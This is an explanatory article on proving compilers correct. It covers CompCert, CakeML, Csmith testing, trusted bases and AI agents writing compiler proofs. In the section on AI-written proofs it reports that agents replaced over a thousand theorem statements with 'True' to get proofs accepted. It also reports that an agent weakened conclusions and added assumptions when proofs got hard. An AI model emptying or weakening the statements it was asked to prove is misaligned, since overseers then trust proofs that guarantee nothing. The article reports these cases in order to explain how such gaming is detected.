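# Verifying machine code written by AI, compared with proving compilers correct

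## What happens between source code and a running binary, and what does it mean to prove a program correct?

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. Nearly all software depends on compilers. A faulty compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code has none. Some researchers have responded by proving a compiler correct, which means giving a mathematical proof, checkable by a computer, that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example.

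Large language models now write low-level code as well. A proof about a compiler is a proof about its translation rules. A learned code generator (a trained model that outputs machine code or something close to it) has no fixed list of such rules, so assurance about its output has to come mostly from checking each piece of code. How much a check can establish depends on what happens to a program before it reaches the processor, and on what "correct" means.

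The difference between source code and machine code matters even to people who never look at machine code. Leroy pointed out in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) that people who prove things about software almost always work on the source. The processor runs the compiled code instead, so a compiler bug can void their proof.

### One function, from C to bytes

Here is a C function that multiplies a number by eight:

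`unsigned f(unsigned x) { return x * 8; }`

On an ordinary PC the type `unsigned` holds 32 bits, so x is a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

According to its manual, GCC, the GNU project's compiler, works in up to four stages: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. Preprocessing expands macros (abbreviations) and pulls in other files, and f needs neither. Most of the difficulty lies in compilation proper, which begins by parsing the text into a tree. The tree for f has a return statement at the top, a multiplication beneath it, and the variable x and the constant 8 beneath the multiplication. The compiler also works out types at this point.

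From the tree the compiler produces an intermediate representation (IR), a form of the program between source and machine code. By luck, the reference manual of LLVM, an open-source framework on which many compilers rest, uses multiplication by eight as its own example of IR:

`%result = mul i32 %X, 8`

Here `i32` means a 32-bit integer. Optimisation then rewrites the IR into something faster or smaller. In the manual's example the line becomes

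`%result = shl i32 %X, 3`

which shifts the bits of X three places to the left. Three extra zeros at the end of a binary number multiply it by eight, just as one extra zero at the end of a decimal number multiplies it by ten. Compilers apply a great many rewrites of this sort, one after another, and a mistake in any of them can corrupt a program.

So far the code is not tied to any particular processor. In the design that LLVM documents for its code generator, instruction selection chooses instructions that the target processor has. These instructions initially use an unlimited number of imaginary registers. The processor has few real registers, which are small storage slots inside it, so register allocation maps the imaginary registers onto the real ones and moves whatever does not fit to memory. There is little to allocate for f. By convention, it receives its argument in the register `edi`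 and returns its result in `eax`.

x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, has two good ways to multiply by 8. One is the shift, as in Kovah's course slides *Intro x86-64*, where a compiler translates an unsigned `a * 8` into the single instruction `shl eax, 3`. Since f's argument starts in a different register, f must first copy it to `eax`. The other is `lea`, an instruction meant for computing memory addresses that can also multiply by 1, 2, 4 or 8. Compilers often use it for small constants, as Godbolt showed in *Multiplying with a constant* (2025).

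| | Assembly | Machine code, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| With a shift | `mov eax, edi` · `shl eax, 3` · `ret` | `89 F8` · `C1 E0 03` · `C3` |
| With an address computation | `lea eax, [rdi*8]` · `ret` | `8D 04 FD 00 00 00 00` · `C3` |

The middle column is assembly, machine code in readable notation. The assembler, a separate program much simpler than the compiler, uses the processor's encoding tables to produce the right-hand column. In OSDev Wiki's *X86-64 Instruction Encoding*, `eax` has the number 000 and `edi` the number 111. The byte `F8` is 11 111 000 in binary, where the first two bits mark both operands as registers, the next three are `edi`, and the last three are `eax`. The final `C3` is `ret`, the return to the caller, as a disassembly listing from GNU confirms. The four zero bytes in the `lea` version are a constant 0 that this form of the instruction requires, and Godbolt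 notes that compilers avoid this form where they can.

These bytes go into an object file, which cannot run yet. If another file calls f, its object file has a blank where f's address belongs. The linker joins the object files into one binary and fills in the missing addresses.

### Semantics, undefined behaviour and refinement

Proving that six bytes correctly implement a line of C requires a mathematical definition of what each does. The semantics of a language defines what every program in it does. Under C's semantics, f(x) is 8x modulo 2³². So f(5) is 40, and f(536,870,912) is 0, because eight times that number is 2³², one more than the largest value an `unsigned` can hold, and unsigned arithmetic wraps around to zero. Machine instructions have a semantics too. `shl eax, 3` multiplies the content of `eax` by eight, modulo 2³², and also changes some of the processor's status flags, which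 `lea` does not change.

No caller of f relies on those flags, so the difference should not count against either version. Leroy therefore compares only observable behaviour, which consists of whether a program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", together with its record of input and output. The C standard's informal counterpart is the "as-if" rule, which lets a compiler rearrange a program in any way that preserves the observable behaviour of the program as written.

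A C program can "go wrong" by performing an operation whose behaviour is undefined, meaning that C guarantees nothing about what happens. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from a study group of the C standards committee, gives the example x * 4 / 4. If x is unsigned and equals 2,000,000,000, the multiplication wraps to 3,705,032,704 and the division gives 926,258,176. If x is signed, the overflow is undefined, and the compiler may cancel the two operations and return x. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, overflow is also undefined in addition, subtraction and left shifts of signed numbers. If f had used signed integers, it would have had no defined result for any x above 268,435,455.

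This is deliberate. Chris Lattner explained in the LLVM Project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) that the designers of C wanted speed, and that defining every case would make programs slower. Processors differ, for example, in what they do when a program shifts a 32-bit number by 32 places: x86 leaves the number unchanged and PowerPC produces zero. If C defined the result, compilers would have to add an instruction to many shifts. Because C doesn't, programmers have to avoid such cases themselves. Svoboda's draft describes one common mistake, which is to guard against signed overflow with the test `if (x + 1 > x)`. The test can fail only after an overflow has happened, so many compilers treat it as always true and delete it. The binary then lacks a safety check that is in the source, even though the compiler has made no error.

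A definition of correct translation has to allow for this. The usual one is refinement: the target program does only what the source program allows. Write S for the source, T for the target, and S ⇓ B for "S can run with observable behaviour B". Leroy's version is then

if S is safe, then for every B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

where "safe" means that S never goes wrong. The implication runs one way only, because a source program may permit several behaviours. C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates many expressions, and the compiler picks one. The condition about safety is there for cases like a division by zero whose result the program never uses. An optimiser will drop the useless division, and T then runs smoothly where S would have gone wrong. Exact equality would forbid that improvement.

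Both machine-code versions of f refine the C function. The `lea` version reads the 64-bit register `rdi`, whose lower half is `edi` and whose upper half may contain leftover data. That data doesn't affect the result, because the lowest 32 bits of a number times eight depend only on the lowest 32 bits of that number, and `eax` receives only the lowest 32 bits of the product. This argument covers every possible input, and proofs about machine code are made up of arguments like it.

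### Testing, solvers and proof assistants

Someone who distrusted that argument could run the code. A function with 32 bits of input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a PC can test them all in seconds. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, around 3 followed by 38 zeros, so a tester can only try some of them and infer the rest. Choosing which inputs to try is harder for compiled code than for source code. Leroy gives the example of loop unrolling, an optimisation that copies the body of a loop several times to save on jumps. This creates boundary cases that do not exist in the source loop, and a tester who plans from the source will miss them.

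An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bits and arrays can be true. It can check that two computations agree on every input, without running them, by searching for an input on which they differ. For example, it can search for a 32-bit x for which x * 8 differs from x shifted left by 3. If the solver reports that no such x exists, the two are equal for every 32-bit x. If the 3 were mistyped as a 4, it would return a counterexample such as x = 1, where the multiplication gives 8 and the shift gives 16. No human has to supply any reasoning, but a solver may run for hours without an answer, and a loop with no fixed limit on its repetitions does not translate into a single formula of this kind without further help. Solvers are also large programs with bugs of their own.

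With proof assistants such as Rocq (until recently called Coq), Lean and HOL Light, a person instead writes out a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the proof checker accepts or rejects each step. For the shift, one could prove that in arithmetic on any number of bits, shifting left by k places multiplies by 2ᵏ. The proof is by induction on k. Shifting by zero places changes nothing, and each further place doubles the number, dropping any bit that overflows the word. This theorem covers every width and every k, while the solver's answer covered only 32 bits and a shift of 3. The theorem can also serve as a step in larger proofs, up to a proof about a whole compiler.

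The work is heavier and starts before the proof. Sandrine Blazy, one of CompCert's developers, said in an interview with ETAPS, a group of software conferences, that you first write a specification and then prove that the software satisfies it. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, for example "for every x below 2²⁹, f returns 8x". Finding the proof may take ingenuity, but checking it takes none, and the result is the same whoever or whatever found it. If a person or a language model makes a mistake in the proof, the checker rejects it rather than accepting a false theorem.

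A proof depends on things it does not check, which make up its trusted base. If a proof covers f only down to its assembly text, the assembler that turns `shl eax, 3` into `C1 E0 03` is in the trusted base. So are the proof checker, the formal description of the x86 instructions and the processor.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The code is verified" can mean that the compiler is right for all programs. Leroy treats a compiler as a function Comp that either returns a target program or reports an error, and calls it verified if there is a formal proof that

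for all S and T, if Comp(S) = T, then T is a correct translation of S

The definition allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing code. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy the definition but be useless. The theorem rules out wrong translations that go unnoticed.

It can also mean that one particular output matches one particular input. The argument about `lea` above established this for f. That argument would hold even if the compiler had many bugs or a person had typed the bytes by hand, but it doesn't show how the same compiler would translate x * 10.

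Proving a program correct can also mean proving that it meets its specification, whether or not it faithfully translates another program. Leroy distinguishes this from correct translation with the specification "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program meets the specification even though the translation is wrong.

The opposite case, where the fault is in the source, is more common in practice. Suppose a programmer uses f to convert a file's size from bytes to bits. For a file of 512 mebibytes, which is 536,870,912 bytes, f returns 0. A compiler proved correct would preserve this error, because the source code specifies that result. Proving that "f returns 8x modulo 2³²" would not reveal the problem, since the statement is true of the code, but trying to prove that "f returns the number of bits in the file" would. A proof shows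 that a program meets a written specification, but a person still has to judge whether the specification says what its user wanted.

If a compiler is correct for all programs, every binary it produces matches its source code. If someone has also proved that the source code meets a specification, the binary meets it too. But no number of correct binaries can prove that the compiler is correct for all programs.

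A learned code generator has no translation rules to reason about, so the claim about all programs is out of reach. The claims about a single piece of code can still be proved, because they concern the finished code, however it was produced. Leroy proved that an untrusted compiler gives as strong a guarantee as a verified one if a verified checker examines every output and rejects any it cannot confirm, which is called translation validation. The checker needs a source program to compare the output against, such as a C function that a user asks a model to turn into faster machine code. If the user instead describes the task in English and the model writes machine code directly, there is no S in the formula, and somebody has to write a specification before anything can be proved.

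## How can a compiler be proved correct for every program it will ever translate?

A compiler accepts infinitely many programs, so nobody can check its output for each one. But it has finitely many translation rules, and a proof can cover each rule instead. *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) gave such a proof for a compiler that handled only addition. *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (Hutton and Bahr, 2017) describes it as the first published paper on compiler verification. Researchers have since extended the method to most of C, and in 2026 AI agents wrote several proofs of this kind.

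### A complete proof in miniature

McCarthy and Painter's machine had one working register and numbered memory cells for intermediate results. A stack machine makes the same argument shorter. The expressions here are whole numbers, sums and products, such as `(2 + 3) * 4`. Their semantics takes three lines:

```
value(n)       = n
value(e1 + e2) = value(e1) + value(e2)
value(e1 * e2) = value(e1) × value(e2)
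```

The machine keeps a stack, a pile of numbers that it can reach only from the top. PUSH n puts n on top. ADD takes off the top two numbers and puts their sum on, and MUL does the same with their product. If the stack holds fewer than two numbers, ADD and MUL have no defined result. The compiler has three rules as well:

```
compile(n)       = PUSH n
compile(e1 + e2) = compile(e1), compile(e2), ADD
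compile(e1 * e2) = compile(e1), compile(e2), MUL
```

Write n : s for the stack s with n on top of it, and run(c, s) for the stack that results from running the code c on the stack s. The theorem is

for every expression e and every stack s, run(compile(e), s) = value(e) : s

So the compiled code leaves the right number on top of the stack and everything beneath it unchanged. It also never reaches an ADD or MUL with too few numbers on the stack, since the result would then be undefined.

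The proof is by induction on the expression. It shows that the theorem holds for single numbers, and then that it holds for a sum or product if it holds for the two parts. Every expression consists of numbers joined by finitely many sums and products, so the theorem holds for every expression.

For a number n, the code is PUSH n, which turns s into n : s, and value(n) is n. For a sum, the code runs in three stages:

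1. compile(e1) turns s into value(e1) : s, by the assumption about e1.
2. compile(e2) turns this into value(e2) : value(e1) : s, by the assumption about e2.
3. ADD turns this into value(e1) + value(e2) on top of s, which is value(e1 + e2) : s by the definition of value.

The case for products is the same with MUL, which completes the proof. The theorem has to cover every stack s because stage 2 starts from a stack that already holds value(e1), and a theorem about empty stacks alone would not apply there.

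For `(2 + 3) * 4` the compiler produces five instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| PUSH 2 | 2 |
| PUSH 3 | 3, 2 |
| ADD | 5 |
| PUSH 4 | 4, 5 |
| MUL | 20 |

The first three instructions are compile(2 + 3), and they leave 5, as the theorem requires.

A wrong rule makes the proof fail at a specific step. Suppose someone adds subtraction, with an instruction SUB that computes the top number minus the one below it. The code for `3 - 3` still gives 0, so a test of only that expression would miss the error. But stage 3 of the proof fails because it requires value(e2) − value(e1) to equal value(e1) − value(e2), which is false in general.

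McCarthy and Painter had to do a little more work because their compiled code could overwrite its own intermediate results. Their compiler takes a number t as a second input and uses only memory cells from t upwards. For a sum, it saves the value of e1 in cell t and then compiles e2 with t + 1, so the code for e2 cannot overwrite the saved value. Their theorem therefore states that no cell below t changes.

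Both proofs are short because the compilers have few rules and because the source language and the machine each have an exact semantics. The compilers also build the code for an expression out of the code for its parts, which makes induction possible. McCarthy and Painter pointed out that adding another operation, such as multiplication, means adding one case to the proof.

### From expressions to C

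This simple induction doesn't work for loops. The value of a sum depends only on the values of its parts, but a loop may run its body a million times or never stop. A C program also reads and writes memory and produces output as it runs. McCarthy and Painter's machine had no jump instructions, which they called a severe restriction. The proofs of CompCert, the C compiler, handle loops by covering a program's execution one step at a time.

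Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described an early version of CompCert. It translated Clight, a large subset of C, into assembly for PowerPC processors, in 14 passes with eight intermediate languages on the way:

| From | To | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Clight | C#minor | Simplifies loops and makes every memory access explicit |
| C#minor | Cminor | Decides which local variables must live in memory |
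| Cminor | CminorSel | Selects operations that the processor has |
| CminorSel | RTL | Builds a graph of simple instructions with unlimited imaginary registers |
| RTL | RTL | Optimises, for example by computing constants in advance |
| RTL | LTL | Allocates real registers |
| LTL | LTLin | Turns the graph into a list with labels and jumps |
| LTLin | Linear | Moves values between registers and the stack, and sets up function calls |
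| Linear | Mach | Lays out each function's area of the stack |
| Mach | PowerPC assembly | Writes out the final instructions |

Leroy called the compiler itself unremarkable, built with textbook techniques from the early 1990s. Unusually, every language in the table has a formal semantics. Several of the languages differ only slightly, because he found it more convenient to treat each variation as a separate language. The proof does not cover the parser that runs before the chain or the assembler and linker that run after it, and testers have found bugs in that unproved code. The current release, 3.18 of August 2026, also generates code for ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors.

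In the notation used earlier for refinement, where S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B, the theorem is

for all S, T and B: if Comp(S) = T, S ⇓ B, and B is not "going wrong", then T ⇓ B

The exception for going wrong covers undefined behaviour. If S reads outside an array, the theorem guarantees nothing about T. But CompCert leaves fewer cases undefined than the C standard does. Its semantics fixes the order in which a program evaluates expressions and the result of signed overflow. The guard `if (x + 1 > x)`, which many compilers delete, therefore has a defined meaning in CompCert that the compiled program must preserve.

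### Simulation

To prove the theorem for one pass, Leroy defines a relation, written ~, between states of the source program and states of its translation. A state records the current point in the program, the contents of registers and memory, and the function calls still in progress. The proof shows that the two starting states are related and that every step of the source has a match:

```
source         s1  ── one step ──▶  s2
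                ~                    ~
translation    t1  ──  steps   ──▶  t2
```

Write s1 ~ t1 when state s1 of the source program matches state t1 of its translation. If s1 ~ t1 and the source steps from s1 to s2, the translation must be able to go from t1 to some t2 with s2 ~ t2, performing the same input and output on the way. This is called a forward simulation. Applying it to each step in turn matches a whole run of the source, however long.

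Some passes delete instructions, so the translated program may match a source step by doing nothing. Without a further condition, a source program that loops forever could match a translated program that does nothing forever. To rule this out, the proof assigns each source state a non-negative whole number that must decrease whenever the translated program does nothing. The number can't decrease forever, so the translated program must eventually take a step.

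Forward simulation shows that T can do whatever S does. Refinement is the converse, that S allows whatever T does. The two can differ when a program has more than one possible behaviour. If T could print either 1 or 2, for example, a forward simulation might cover only the 1. Sequential machine code, however, always does the same thing given the same inputs. Suppose S never goes wrong and T ⇓ B. S has some behaviour B′, because every program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. By the forward theorem, T ⇓ B′. Since T has only one behaviour, B′ = B, and therefore S ⇓ B.

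Proving refinement directly, starting from the machine code, would be harder. For example, the function that multiplies x by eight does so with a copy followed by a shift. Between those two instructions, the processor is in a state that corresponds to no state of the C program, and the proof would have to account for every such intermediate state. When a proof starts from the source, the instructions that each operation turns into are already known.

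The proofs of the separate passes then combine easily. If every behaviour of the assembly is a behaviour of the RTL program, and every behaviour of the RTL program is a behaviour of the C program, then every behaviour of the assembly is a behaviour of the C program. Developers who add a pass need to prove only that pass correct.

### One pass in detail: register allocation

The difficult part of such a proof is choosing the relation. Leroy's example is register allocation, simplified here by showing the imaginary registers as variables. A function that computes 8x + y is called with x = 5 and y = 2. The pass has assigned x, a and b to register R1 and y to R2.

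| Point | Source | Translation | Variables still needed | Registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a := x * 8` | `R1 := R1 * 8` | x = 5, y = 2 | R1 = 5, R2 = 2 |
| 2 | `b := a + y` | `R1 := R1 + R2` | a = 40, y = 2 | R1 = 40, R2 = 2 |
| 3 | `return b` | `return R1` | b = 42 | R1 = 42, R2 = 2 |

(The last two columns give the situation just before the instruction runs.)

In Leroy's relation, two states match if they are at the same point, have the same memory, and agree on the value of every variable live at that point. A variable is live if the program may still read its current value. The relation can't require every variable to equal its register, because at point 2 x is still 5 in the source while R1 already holds 40. The translation is still right, since nothing reads x again.

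Suppose two states match and the next instruction computes a value and stores it in a variable r. If r is not live afterwards, the pass deletes the instruction and the states still match. If r is live, the instruction's inputs are live too, so both programs compute the same result. The source stores it in r and the translation stores it in r's register, so they agree on r. Any other variable that is live afterwards was also live before. It agreed with its register then, and it still does unless the translation has just overwritten that register.

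So the only condition on the allocation is that when an instruction writes to r, no other variable that is live afterwards may share r's register. If the pass had also put y in R1, the first instruction would have replaced y's value of 2 with 40. Compiler writers had followed such rules for decades, and Leroy was pleased to find that they are exactly what the proof requires. CompCert uses a small verified checker to confirm that each allocation obeys the rules, so the algorithm that picks the registers does not itself have to be proved correct.

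This argument does not depend on the example program. The full proof has a case for each of the eight kinds of RTL instruction, much as the proof for the stack machine had a case for each kind of expression.

### What it cost

CompCert's first proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. By Leroy's count, 14% of those lines are the compiler, 10% define the languages, and 76% are proof. A single pass needed 1,500 to 3,000 lines. CompCert has since grown a good deal, and *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 149,038 lines in the part of version 3.17 that translates C to x86-64 assembly.

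Verified compilers also tend to produce slower code, because every optimisation needs a proof or a verified checker. In Leroy's tests, CompCert's code was 12% slower than GCC's at the `-O2` setting. When Wang and colleagues compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2 on 29 small programs, GCC's code took about 20% less time. GCC's code took less than half as long as CompCert's on a larger particle-physics program, but the two were almost level on the database SQLite.

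### A compiler that compiles itself inside the logic

Rocq turns CompCert's verified functions into OCaml code, and the ordinary OCaml compiler, which nobody has proved correct, turns that code into the program people use. CakeML, a compiler for a large part of the functional language Standard ML, removes this dependence on an unproved compiler. Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens built it in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to HOL Light, and presented it in 2014.

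CakeML's theorem covers every step from a program's text to the bytes of machine code, including parsing and instruction encoding. It allows one kind of failure, which is that the compiled program may run out of memory and stop early.

The compiler can then translate itself, in four steps:

1. The compiler starts out as a mathematical function in HOL4. Its developers prove that, for every program, the bytes it returns behave as the program does.
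2. An automatic tool rewrites this function as a program P in CakeML's own language and proves that P computes the function.
3. HOL4 evaluates the function on P by logical inference. The result is a theorem that the compiler, given P, returns one particular string of bytes.
4. Together these theorems imply that those bytes, when a processor runs them, compute the compiler function.

No outside compiler takes part. The evaluation in step 3 is itself a proof, made up of a very large number of small inferences.

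### Proofs without a human prover

All the proofs so far needed experts to guide a proof assistant. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) describes a tool that needs no such guidance. Given the definition of a compiler for a language new to the tool, it proves the compiler correct without hints from the user. Earlier automatic systems, such as Cobalt and Rhodium, were tied to one fixed language. The research, from Chlipala's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is due to appear in January 2027 at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages.

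An e-graph is a data structure that stores equal expressions in groups. Given the rule that `a + b` equals `b + a`, it can record that `(x + y) * (z + w)` has four equal forms without writing out all four. To prove two expressions equal, a program can put both into an e-graph, apply known equations, and check whether they end up in the same group. Much of a compiler proof consists of equalities like this. In the stack-machine proof, the case for sums amounted to rewriting `run(compile(e1 + e2), s)` into `value(e1 + e2) : s`.

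The tool applies only to some compilers, and Chlipala acknowledges that these look little like GCC. They translate functional languages, and each intermediate form has a type system that rules out crashes. One typical pass rewrites functions so that they pass their result to another function instead of returning it. Another collects the variables that an inner function uses from its enclosing scope and passes them explicitly. *Pyrosome* (Jamner, Kammer and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, had already made compilers of this kind easier to extend by letting someone who adds a feature to a language keep the existing proofs and verify only the addition. Compilers for C, which has raw memory and undefined behaviour, still need proofs like CompCert's.

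### Proofs written by AI agents

Language models can work on more than one family of compilers, because they write ordinary proofs that a proof assistant checks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes trying this on CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The task was to prove the correctness of a pass that names every intermediate result, so that `(2 + 3) * 4` becomes "let a be 2 + 3, let b be a * 4, return b". Paraskevopoulou had once attempted this proof by hand and set it aside as too complex.

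Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used as a template a proof for a related pass that human experts had spent several months on. In about 96 hours it produced 7,800 lines of Rocq, compared with the template's 5,300. Paraskevopoulou gave directions in plain language and wrote none of the proof. The theorem covered only programs that terminate. The agent proved by counterexample that the template's method for programs that run forever does not work for the new pass. In a later essay, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Paraskevopoulou reported that models had extended the proof to such programs and to a richer source language.

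A whole compiler followed in May. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, which compiles a small language modelled on Fortran to ARM assembly. Claude Code wrote it over 34 days under Rinard's supervision. Axon has about 38,000 lines of Lean, including 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs. One theorem establishes refinement, and another guarantees that the compiler produces code for every well-formed program, which rules out a useless compiler that rejects everything. Axon uses a verified checker to examine the result of each optimisation.

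Rinard did not read the verified code. The proofs caught mistakes that tests had missed. For example, the code generator produced nothing for one way of copying a floating-point number, and the proof failed until the agent added the missing case. But the theorems depend on definitions of the source language and the processor, about 700 lines together, which the agent also wrote and Rinard only skimmed. These definitions differ from the hardware in one place, because an ARM processor rounds once when it multiplies and adds in a single instruction, while Axon's definition rounds twice. Axon's language is also much simpler than C, with no user-defined procedures.

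Proof remains the slow part, even for an agent. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had Claude Code implement three optimisations twice, once with a full proof and once with a checker for each output. The proved version of constant propagation, which replaces variables with constants, took 9 hours and 40 minutes of the agent's time and 59 prompts from Rinard. The checked version took 1 hour and 10 minutes and 15 prompts. Across the three optimisations, the proved versions took between 8 and 20 times as long as the checked ones, or about four times as long if one includes the work of improving the checker. The agent also kept trying to make the proved optimisations less ambitious. Still, ten hours is a short time for the constant propagation proof, which is more than 6,000 lines long.

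In the largest project to date, Wang and colleagues had agents port the verified core of CompCert 3.17 from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed the work for about six weeks, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra, completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. They had the existing Rocq proofs as a guide, so they did not have to discover how to prove a C compiler correct. But they had to find new constructions where Rocq and Lean differ, for example to represent the endless output of a program that never stops.

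The port also exposed the main weakness of AI-written proofs. A proof checker confirms that a proof fits its theorem, but not that the theorem is the intended one. While translating CompCert's definitions, the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with `True`, which is trivial to prove and guarantees nothing, so Lean accepted the files. Other agents found the problem by comparing the statements with the Rocq originals, and this kind of review and repair used about 59% of the project's tokens. Rinard also saw Claude Code weaken conclusions and slip in extra assumptions when a proof became difficult.

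If a lemma has been emptied of content, later proofs that need it usually fail and expose the problem, but nobody would notice an emptied main theorem without reading it. A new compiler has no original to compare with, so a person has to read the main theorem and the definitions it depends on. In Axon, these are a small fraction of the whole.

After the port, Wang and colleagues gave Astra 24 hours of working time to make compiled programs faster while keeping the main theorem intact. Astra added three optimisations with proofs. One of them, instruction scheduling, swaps neighbouring instructions that do not depend on each other, and it needs a looser relation than register allocation does. Suppose the source runs `a := x + 1` and then `b := y * 2`, and the translation reverses them. After one step, the source has the new `a` and the translation has the new `b`. Astra's relation permits this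 temporary disagreement but requires the two to agree again once both instructions have run.

The compiler passes Astra wrote are ordinary functions with fixed rules, so their proofs cover every program they will ever translate. Astra itself is a learned model, and no theorem covers the code it may write in future. On 29 small programs, the code produced by the improved compiler ran in 11.7% less time than the original CompCert's. In a parallel attempt on the Rocq version, Astra achieved a 2.3% reduction and added no new pass. Each figure comes from a single attempt, and Astra tuned its changes on the same programs, so other programs may gain less.

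## What do compiler proofs leave out, and have proved compilers been more reliable?

If CompCert's proof works as intended, its optimiser should have none of the bugs that testers find in other compilers, and any remaining bugs should be in the parts outside the proof. Random testing has supported both predictions. But the unproved parts are larger than one might expect, and the theorem doesn't cover some properties that users care about.

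### Csmith

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with random C programs. A tool called Csmith generates a program, several compilers translate it, and the testers run the resulting binaries. Each binary ends by printing a checksum of the program's global variables. The testers don't need to know the correct checksum in advance, because if one binary's checksum differs from the rest, the compiler that produced that binary is probably wrong.

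Comparing compilers' results reveals bugs only if the test program has a single meaning. If a program overflows a signed integer, for example, correct compilers may produce different results, so a difference isn't evidence of a bug. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. The programs Csmith generates avoid all the undefined kinds, and their results don't depend on the compiler's choices. Loop counters change only in the loop's header and never exceed the bounds of the array. Arithmetic that might overflow goes through wrapper functions that guard against it. Csmith also tracks where each pointer may point, and discards any new piece of code that might use an invalid one.

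Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, and every one both crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code. For example, one version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. GCC and LLVM still produced some wrong code with optimisation switched off. The team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. They stopped testing each commercial compiler after finding a few bugs, so these counts can't be used to rank the compilers.

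Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which nobody had proved correct. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false. CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. In two other bugs, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's model of the processor had no limit on that number. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong binary resulted.

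Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, despite about six years of processor time spent looking. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result doesn't cover those features. CompCert also optimises less than GCC, which gives it fewer opportunities for error, but this can't fully explain the difference in reliability because GCC and LLVM had bugs even with their optimisers off.

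Unproved compilers still have many bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 found in 72 hours of testing, 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM, with 26 of them in the optimising stages. But these are mostly crashes and failed internal checks, and a compiler that crashes does less harm than one that silently produces a wrong binary.

### What CompCert's proof takes on trust

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, went through everything that could make CompCert's output wrong despite the proof. They also collected the bugs found since the Csmith study, none of which was in a verified part.

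| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Extraction to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | They preserve the meaning of the verified functions | None known to cause wrong code |
| Unproved front end | It reads the program text correctly | Rare cases, such as an array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
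| Semantics of C | It matches the C standard and real systems | It assumes that memory never runs out, with no known ill effect |
| Model of the processor | It describes every effect of each instruction | Several instructions changed registers that the model left unchanged |
| Final expansion and printing of assembly | It writes out the instructions that the proof assumed | Silent wrong code on four processor families |
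| Assembler, linker and libraries | They work correctly and follow the same conventions as CompCert | None listed |

Most of the bugs were at the very end of the compiler. For example, CompCert's proof treats copying a block of memory as one instruction, but the processors have no such instruction, so unproved OCaml code replaces it with a series of loads and stores. That code must choose registers that are safe to use. In that code, a faulty test for whether two registers were the same led to wrong machine code on 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V, and neither the compiler nor the assembler reported anything.

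The processor model's errors about registers did no damage, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. If a developer had added an optimisation that stored important values there, every proof would still have succeeded, but the compiled programs would have been wrong.

Rinard's Axon compiler had a similar problem. Its register allocator used a register called x18, which the ARM version of macOS reserves. A test program exposed the mistake, and Rinard thinks that a project relying on proof alone could easily have missed it. A definition of the processor's instructions does not include the operating system's rules about which registers programs may use.

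A theorem can also leave out common ways of using the compiler. CompCert's theorem originally covered only programs compiled as a single file, but most large C programs consist of many files, compiled separately and joined by a linker. Researchers found two compiler bugs while extending the proof to cover separate compilation.

Monniaux and Boulmé consider most of these bugs ordinary software faults that systematic tests would have caught. They point out that academics have put much effort into removing the need to trust extraction, even though nobody has found an extraction bug that matters to CompCert. They think checking CompCert's description of assembly against real processors should come first.

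### Shortening the list

The unproved part of the memory-copying code has since become smaller. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes work at Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear reactors. A new proved pass breaks each copy into pieces that match single hardware operations, so only a simple piece-by-piece translation remains unproved. The pass also uses the processor more efficiently, making the functions that copy input signals 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome had not yet put this version into its production tools.

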